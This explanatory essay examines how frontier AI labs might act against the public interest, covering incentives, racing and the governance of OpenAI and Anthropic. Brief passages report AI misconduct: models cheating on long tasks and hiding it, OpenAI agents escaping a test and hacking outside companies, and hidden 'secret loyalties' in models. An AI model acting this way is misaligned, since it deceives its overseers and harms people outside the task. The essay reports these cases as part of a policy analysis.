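# The risk that a frontier AI lab acts against the public interest, and how outsiders could detect it

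## What does it mean for an AI lab to act against the public interest?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies decide what to build, how much to test it, who may use it and what to disclose about it, and they make most of those decisions in private. They could come to put revenue, a competitive lead or the interests of a few ambitious insiders ahead of the people their decisions affect.

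California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53*, archived by AGORA, 2025). It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains such models and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Outsiders know these companies largely through what they publish. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eight of the policies included conditions for halting development. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. Internal deployment is much harder to see from outside. It is a lab's use of its own models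 inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that these internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the ones customers get.

### Lab misalignment and model misalignment

Lab misalignment is a lasting gap between the goals a lab pursues and what the public interest requires, whether or not anyone intends it. The gap must be lasting because every company makes bad decisions, and a single one is weak evidence of misalignment. The goals that count are those evident in the lab's decisions, which may differ from those in its mission statement.

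An AI model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. For example, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that current models quite commonly cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and do not make the cheating clear in their output. This is a fault in the product but poor evidence about the company's aims, because a lab can sincerely want an honest model and fail to get one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned to date on essentially all available measures, but also reports problematic actions by early internal versions.

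A company can also harm its users with a model that does what it is told. Kwon and Casper describe a company that gives a capable internal model full access to users' behavior, emotional responses and social connections to tune the algorithms that keep them engaged. If the model followed its instructions perfectly, the users' complaint would be against the company, and a more obedient model would make things worse for them.

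It matters whom a model is aligned with. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) allows that this could be the user, the designer, the company, or a person the system affects. If a model is aligned only with its lab, the public depends on the lab for protection.

### The surgeon who earns by the operation

Economists call this kind of dependence a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot fully check the work. For example, a patient with a sore knee may rely on advice from a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation. The surgeon knows far more than the patient about whether surgery would help, which is an information asymmetry, and earns more if the patient agrees to it. Even if the knee recovers after surgery, the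 patient may not find out whether it would have recovered anyway.

There is decent evidence that payment incentives matter. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) compared 304,908 joint operations on patients of the US Military Health System, which uses both salaried surgeons in its own hospitals and civilian surgeons who charge per procedure. An operation counted as low-value if earlier research gave little reason to expect a benefit for that kind of patient. Low-value operations made up 35% of the total under fee-for-service and 20% under salary. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a low-value operation were still 41% higher under fee-for-service. The study is observational, so something other than pay may explain part of the gap. When active-duty personnel were excluded, the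 pattern reversed for two of the five procedures studied.

I don't think greed fully explains this. Schoenfeld and colleagues also mention surgeons who come to believe that a doubtful operation works unusually well in their own hands, and surgeons who are paid a salary still perform plenty of low-value surgery.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply the same reasoning to companies whose automated systems make decisions about people. Their main examples are employment, housing, education and credit. They argue that these companies count as the public's agents, even though the public never hired them, because the companies control choices that make people's lives better or worse, outsiders cannot observe the effort or the compromises behind those choices, and the law already gives the companies duties toward the public. Extending the argument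 to frontier labs requires more justification, because the law has settled much less about what a lab owes to whom.

An agent may underinvest in quality that nobody can see, or focus on fixing the errors that people are most likely to notice. An AI lab would do both if it trained away embarrassing answers and neglected rare failures on its own servers. In Cofone and Strandburg's view, these failures require only incentives that diverge from the public interest in predictable ways, not bad actors.

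In one respect the public is worse off than the patient, who can ask another surgeon for a second opinion, because only the lab has access to its unreleased model. Kwon and Casper note that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

### Three tests of the public interest

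People disagree about what the public interest is, and a government's wishes do not settle it. In early 2026 the US defense department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as a supplier, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, drew the lesson that democratic structures need renovation, and not that one AI company is more ethical than another. Without an agreed definition, three tests are useful:

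1. Consent: would the people affected accept the decision if they knew what the lab knows?
2. Rules: does the decision comply with the law and with the lab's own promises?
3. Harm: does the benefit outweigh the expected harm to others?

Nobody can apply the consent test directly, because the people affected do not know what the lab knows. The rules test is easier to apply but depends on how demanding the rules are. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer must comply with its own safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a lab that promises little can pass this test easily, because the developer writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

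Applying the harm test requires estimating expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a benefit of $150 million would justify the release. (These figures are invented; real estimates would be far less certain.) The people at risk might still refuse, especially if the benefit went to somebody else.

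### Holding back a powerful model

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the tests can give different results. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. According to its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic instead gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software first.

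The rules test gave almost no guidance. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its safety framework did not require it to hold back. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have demanded it either, and that no government could have stopped a wide release. The claim about governments looked much weaker by June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Krikorian recounts in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. In April, though, a general release would probably have passed the rules test as well as holding back did.

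If Anthropic described the model's abilities accurately, the case that holding it back reduced harm looks fairly strong. Defenders got a head start, and the main drawback for everyone else was delay. But Lie and Schneier (2026) raise two doubts in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*. A security company reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, which suggests that holding back prevented less harm than it seemed to. And about fifty organizations cannot cover hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, where an attacker with specialist knowledge might succeed. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues more generally that locking down such models does not make people safer, although he was criticizing the June order. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns of another harm, that restrictions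 on access can themselves concentrate power.

Consent is the hardest to judge. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model, still found the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Lie and Schneier also thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. They objected that one company decided whose systems to defend first, that it published too little for anyone to check the decision (no rate of false alarms, for instance), and that its mistakes would harm "people who never had a say". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* similarly argues that the limits in Anthropic's military contracts may be sensible, but that elected representatives should set them. So an informed public might accept the outcome but reject the way Anthropic reached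 it.

A more cynical reading is that the whole episode was marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for that view and notes that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months later. The timing is weak evidence of marketing, because Anthropic had said in April that it was developing safeguards for a later general release, and outsiders would have seen much the same thing if that plan was honest.

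A lab can keep using a model that it holds back from release. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

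### Four ways to go wrong

Lab misalignment can take at least four forms, and they differ in how much bad intent they need.

Commercial pressure can lead even well-meaning people at a lab to act against the public interest. A lab might release a model a month early because a rival is about to release one, or cut back a test that would have delayed a launch, while everyone involved believes the risk is acceptable. Employees at frontier labs told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, though this is stronger evidence of what staff fear than of what executives do. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

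Concealing known risks requires intent, though not malice. Someone has to know about the risk and decide to keep it from the people who bear it. They may tell themselves that secrecy protects security or trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right. SB 53 allows redactions for both reasons. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such reasons can be genuine, but expect companies that could lose from disclosure to exaggerate them. A lab that never ran the relevant test is not concealing anything, although it may well be negligent.

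The clearest case of bad intent is a few insiders using AI to gain power. They deliberately plan to take power that others have not agreed to give them, even if they expect people to be grateful. They could do this without the rest of the company knowing. One possible tool is a secret loyalty, which is an AI model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, treats undetected concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems as the two core threats from ungoverned internal use.

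Finally, AI agents may end up making a lab's decisions without anyone intending it. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, files and the internet. Staff let agents write code, then also review it, then choose the next experiment, and each step saves time. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This gradual handoff could leave people formally in charge of decisions that agents make in practice.

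The forms can also overlap. A lab under commercial pressure may launch a system with a known flaw, and someone then has a reason to hide the flaw. An investigator who looked only for people who intend harm would miss much of this conduct.

### How far a lab resembles a misaligned AI

AI safety researchers worry about systems that optimize a stand-in for what people want, gather resources because resources help with almost any goal, hide what they are doing and resist correction. A lab can be described in the same terms. It pursues revenue as a stand-in for human welfare, seeks chips, capital and political influence, and is selective about what it publishes. It can also resist correction. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors led to his return and to changes in the board.

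Much of this is true of anyone with a salary and a career, but a small gap between someone's goals and the public's does little damage when that person has little power. The same gap matters more at a lab because labs have a great deal of money, talent and computing power.

A more important limit of the analogy is that a lab is made of people, who disagree and do not share a single objective. They can object, resign or talk to a reporter, and outsiders can sue the company. There is no guarantee that they will act in the public's favor. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their leverage against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Still, this check has no real counterpart inside a misaligned model. It also depends on people doing the work. If AI agents take over the research and its review, outsiders will still be able to sue, but fewer people will be in a position to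 notice a problem and refuse to take part.

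## Why might a lab do so even if its staff mean well?

A lab's staff will object to a harmful decision only if it looks harmful to them, and several ordinary pressures can make it look reasonable. The simplest is that the company would not pay for most of the damage.

### Who pays if a release goes wrong

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people other than those who make the decision. Suppose that releasing a new model would earn a lab $20 billion and bring the public another $80 billion in benefits. The release also carries some risk of a catastrophe that would cost society $50 trillion. The lab can lose at most what it is worth, $500 billion. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and the benefits arrive whether or not the catastrophe does.)

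The lab breaks even at a risk of 4%, because 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion. Society as a whole, including the lab, breaks even at 0.2%, because 0.2% of $50 trillion is $100 billion. Below 0.2%, both gain from the release, and above 4%, even a selfish lab would hold back. Between those levels, the lab gains and society loses. At a risk of 1%, for instance, the lab gains $20 billion against an expected loss of $5 billion, while society gains $100 billion against an expected loss of $500 billion.

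The range exists because the lab collects 20% of the benefit but bears only 1% of the harm. If the catastrophe cost society just $1 trillion, the lab would bear half of that and be too cautious. It would refuse any risk above 4%, although society would gain from risks of up to 10%. So the argument is strongest for rare, enormous disasters and much weaker for ordinary product failures. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that frontier labs keep the private gains but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their release decisions.

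It is hard to know where real releases fall. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", but that estimate covers AI as a whole. The risk from a single release is presumably much smaller, and could lie inside the range or below it.

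### What could make a lab count more of the harm

A lab with a reputation for carelessness loses business, but the $500 billion already includes that loss, so reputation cannot raise the maximum the lab could lose. Concern about reputation probably does more to prevent small, visible failures.

Customers also want reliable models, so a lab that tests thoroughly may sell more of them. But customers mainly pay to avoid failures that hurt themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of companies that deploy AI, shows that a company may deploy more AI than is best for society when outsiders bear part of the loss from a security breach. The lab's customers can therefore neglect the same people the lab does. Extra testing also takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that this delay risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

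Liability is the most direct remedy, because it makes the lab pay for harm to others. A court could in principle collect the full cost of a $300 billion failure from a lab worth $500 billion, but only 1% of the cost of a $50 trillion one. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that liability can still deter reckless releases, because the same failure of alignment could cause a smaller disaster that the lab would survive to pay for. This seems right, but a lab that worried only about the smaller disasters would still underrate the largest one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also mentions mandatory insurance. A lab would pay the premium before anything went wrong, although somebody would have to estimate the risk.

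The $500 billion figure leaves out the harm that the people who run a lab would themselves suffer in a catastrophe. That risk gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their stake is tiny compared with everyone else's combined.

Caution can also harm the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. In the example, a lab that refused to release at a risk of 0.1% would leave society $50 billion worse off on balance. But holding back usually delays benefits rather than destroying them. If a delay reduced the benefits by a tenth and halved the risk, society would gain from the delay at any risk above 0.04%. The lab might lose far more than a tenth of its earnings, though, because its customers could move to a rival during the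 delay.

### The rival that will release anyway

If a rival has a 50% chance of releasing a similar model anyway, and that model would cause the same risk, holding back prevents only half the risk. The thresholds therefore double, to 8% for the lab and 0.4% for society.

This assumes that a second release adds no danger of its own, for example because both models share a flaw and attackers need only one model. If each release brings a separate risk, the lab's release adds about as much danger as it would without the rival's, and the thresholds stay close to 4% and 0.2%. Society's threshold also stays at 0.2% if the rival's model would have given the public the same benefits. Both cases weaken the argument that a lab may as well release its model because somebody else will.

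It can still start a race. Suppose that the shared risk is 6%, so that a release by either lab costs each of them an expected $30 billion. A lab that releases earns $20 billion. The lab's expected result, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 0 | −30 |
| **Lab releases** | −10 | −10 |

If each lab trusted the other to hold back, both would hold back and neither would lose anything. But if a lab thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will release, it does better to release too. It reasons that the danger is coming anyway, so it may as well earn the $20 billion. The rival can reason the same way, and each lab's preparations give the other more reason for suspicion. Both end up releasing, and each faces an avoidable expected loss of $10 billion.

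With these numbers, the race would end if the labs made a promise that both believed. If the prize for releasing alone rose to $40 billion, each lab would earn more by releasing, whatever its rival did, and trust would no longer be enough to end the race. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' own joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. If only one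 lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down by less, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

Economists disagree about whether a larger danger would make labs stop. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything and both labs suffer any catastrophe. Let π be the probability that the AI is safe, V the value of the prize, D the damage from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. Because the damage term is the same in both, it cancels when a lab compares leading with following, so a bigger catastrophe does not make either lab wait.

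Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can speed up, pause and react to each other at any time, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and at high risk only restraint does. Purely self-interested firms can therefore slow down without government intervention. This model resembles frontier labs more than Tan's single deployment does, because labs release many models and can respond to one another. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, as frontier labs can. And a risk low enough for two firms to keep racing may still be far too high for everyone else.

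There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or move one and a half steps and raise their own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. However, these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. A setback also affected only the player who took the risk, unlike a shared catastrophe, so this is weak evidence about labs.

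Racing may also fail to serve the lab's own goals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, a drawback that a lab overlooks if it treats its rival's plans as fixed.

### What the labs' leaders say

Lab leaders talk about this pressure openly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to coordination between companies and governments, which he argued would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage. He also made a version of the argument about rivals, that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

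When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Sam Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees had been blunter, writing in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

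Competition is also a convenient excuse, so what labs do is better evidence than what their leaders say about it. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke out of a test and hacked outside companies. In late November, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). So a lab can slow down alone, at least briefly, whereas Gan's common rule would add more than four years.

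### Investors, staff and hopeful estimates

Training frontier models takes a great deal of capital, and investors expect a return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". The planned sale is weak evidence that ambition comes first, because someone who believed that a careful lab should lead would also want the money. It is better evidence of future pressure, because a company that has promised growth must explain a six-week delay to the people who bought shares on that promise, whatever its charter says.

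A lab's prevailing views can shift as people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical lab of 100 employees, 40 think the company is moving too fast. If half of those 40 leave, along with a tenth of the other 60, the worried share falls from 40% to 27%. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, gives a real example. An early draft of the company's safety framework did not rule out releasing a model at the highest risk level, "Critical". Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such a model, and OpenAI adopted one. By Saunders's account, many or all of those who had spoken up later left.

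The episode also shows that employees have leverage. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, who are expensive to replace. Selection does not seem to have removed the worried employees, since the signatories of the July statement include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. But an employee gives up less by signing a request that the government help everyone slow down than by refusing to work on the next model.

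Those who stay may also reason toward the answer they prefer. They can do this sincerely, by looking harder for flaws in an unwelcome estimate than in a welcome one. In the example, whether a release serves the public depends on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so staff can easily believe the estimate they hope is true. Saunders thinks that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its possible downsides, and wants people without a stake to review such decisions.

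Lab leaders' alarming public estimates of AI risk, including Amodei's 10–25%, make it hard to argue that they are simply in denial. But people who are pessimistic about AI in general can still be too optimistic about their own next model.

Even if labs' estimates of danger are unbiased, a dangerous release becomes more likely when several labs decide separately. If each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of badly underestimating a danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

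### "We are safer than our rivals"

A lab that cares about the public has a further reason to race if it distrusts the others. Suppose it weighs all of society's gains and losses, and believes its own model carries a 1% risk while a rival's carries 2%. The benefits are the same as before. Releasing its own model would cost society an expected $400 billion, while the rival's release would cost an expected $900 billion. If there is a 50% chance that the rival will release when the lab holds back, holding back has an expected cost of $450 billion. The well-meaning lab therefore releases a model that it expects to do harm, because it expects holding back to do more.

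Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", which equals the damage multiplied by the difference in safety. The more a lab cares about the catastrophe, the larger the premium. The rival may believe the same about its own model, and they cannot both be right. If both models actually carried a 1% risk, holding back would have cost society only $200 billion.

The calculation also depends on the safer lab's release replacing the rival's. If the rival releases anyway and adds its own 2% risk, going first only increases the total risk.

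In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a careful and successful lab raises standards at other labs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says rivals copy the lab's published safety methods. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice also tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. Amodei concedes that this works better for the leading lab and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

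Several kinds of evidence would test such a claim:

- **Safety.** Outsiders could run the same tests on rival models of similar ability and compare how often each lab's systems cause incidents. A lab's own tests of its own models cannot settle this.
- **Imitation.** Rivals should adopt the lab's practices sooner than they otherwise would have. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within a day, which is decent evidence, although Constantin reports that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks.
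- **Acceleration.** If rivals bring their releases forward after the lab's launches, that counts against it. The harm from extra speed could outweigh the better practices.
- **Use of a lead.** A lab that races only because others are reckless should slow down when it is comfortably ahead. Saunders suggests that labs write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing.

The last of these may be the most revealing, because a lab that says it must hurry when it is behind, and must stay ahead to set an example when it is leading, would not slow down in any position. Anthropic's six-week delay counts in its favor. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders would need to know what it gave up and what it expected to gain to judge how much this shows.

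### How much depends on bad faith

The external-cost argument assumes only that a lab makes decisions on behalf of its owners, as companies normally do. It wouldn't apply to leaders who gave full weight to everyone else's losses, but they could still end up in a race if each trusted their own lab more than the others. Selection and honest error can also occur without bad motives. Motivated reasoning involves some self-deception, and it is the hardest to prove because outsiders can't distinguish it from an honest mistake.

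Whether a particular release was good for the lab and bad for the public depends on how risky the model was, and the lab usually holds most of the evidence about that risk.

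## Can a lab's charter, board and owners keep it to its mission?

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, so a board that learned of a dangerous release could in principle stop it. But at most companies the directors are elected by shareholders, who profit from the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to address this conflict by letting a body with a public mission choose directors.

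### What directors owe, and who can sue them

In an ordinary American corporation, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that this rule largely protects directors who consider people other than shareholders. An ordinary board can therefore give up some profit for safety, but it is not obliged to.

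A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

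This duty is weaker than it sounds. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. So a director who owns very valuable shares could read the safety reports and vote for a risky release, with little risk that a court would rule against them.

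The public cannot enforce the duty. Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model might have other legal claims, but could not sue the directors for giving the public too little weight. Only shareholders can do that, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

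Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected in October, 2% of the company would cost $30 billion, while a wealthy charity could afford the $2 million stake that is now enough. The charity would still have to overcome the lenient standard by which courts judge directors' decisions, and most people with $2 million in a company's stock do not want its directors to accept lower returns.

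A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorney general is the closest thing the public has to a representative, and that role mattered in OpenAI's case.

Legal powers are useful only to a body that can use them. Three questions help to judge whether it can:

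1. Does it get the facts?
2. Can it stop a decision?
3. Can it survive the threat of investors and staff leaving?

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more capital, it created for-profit subsidiaries, controlled by the nonprofit, that sold equity to investors and gave it to employees. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $13 billion, so its cap could be as high as $1.3 trillion. A cap that high would limit Microsoft's profits only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

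The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By its own account, the board was not reliably getting the facts, but it could remove him without anyone's permission.

The board could not make its decision last. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft assured them all of jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Altman was back four days after his removal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

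*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that money was a major reason employees opposed the board. They held equity that they had had few chances to sell, and after the dismissal outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy it. A sale completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But employees may also have sincerely thought that the board had made a mistake. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not on concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence that investors overruled a safety decision, though it strongly suggests that a board with full legal authority can lose to employees who can get jobs elsewhere.

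### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Under earlier proposals, the nonprofit would have mainly given out charitable grants and had little control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and the October 2025 conversion gave the nonprofit a good deal more control.

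The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. That stake would not normally give it control, but a memorandum with California's attorney general preserves the foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The memorandum also authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

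On paper, this is the strongest power to stop a release that any public document gives to a body at a frontier lab. But to use it, the committee would have to intervene in the usual process, in which an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee heard about a problem late, or heard only the executives' side, its authority would not help much.

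Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement improved on the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made exceptions for two directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

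Elon Musk, an early funder of the nonprofit, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its mission. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury decided the legal claims of one funder, who now runs a competitor, and not whether OpenAI serves the public. Gadinis (2026) observes in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that Musk and Altman both relied on the law of charities and corporations rather than taking their dispute to Congress or the public. Unless an appeal revives the case, the attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can hold the foundation to its purpose.

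### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent of the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single special share. The share carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested.

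Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who elect their own successors for one-year terms. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) lists four trustees as of late October, with the fifth seat empty. They are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees would depend on others to interpret a worrying test result.

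The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them with people willing to overrule the executives. The release could easily happen before they succeeded. It is also unclear whether the board would consider a release at all. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such decisions.

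Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. If the trust does have a direct veto, those terms matter more than most of what is publicly known about the trust.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out some of the rest from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, shortly before the listing. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a change in majority ownership. The list is short, but directors appointed by the trust presumably see much more.

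The certificate also showed that the trust, though entitled to choose most of the board, did not have a majority in practice. One of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months, until at least early October, the trust's directors could not have outvoted management. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

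As far as is publicly known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These appointments show that the trust works in ordinary times, but not what it would do in a dispute.

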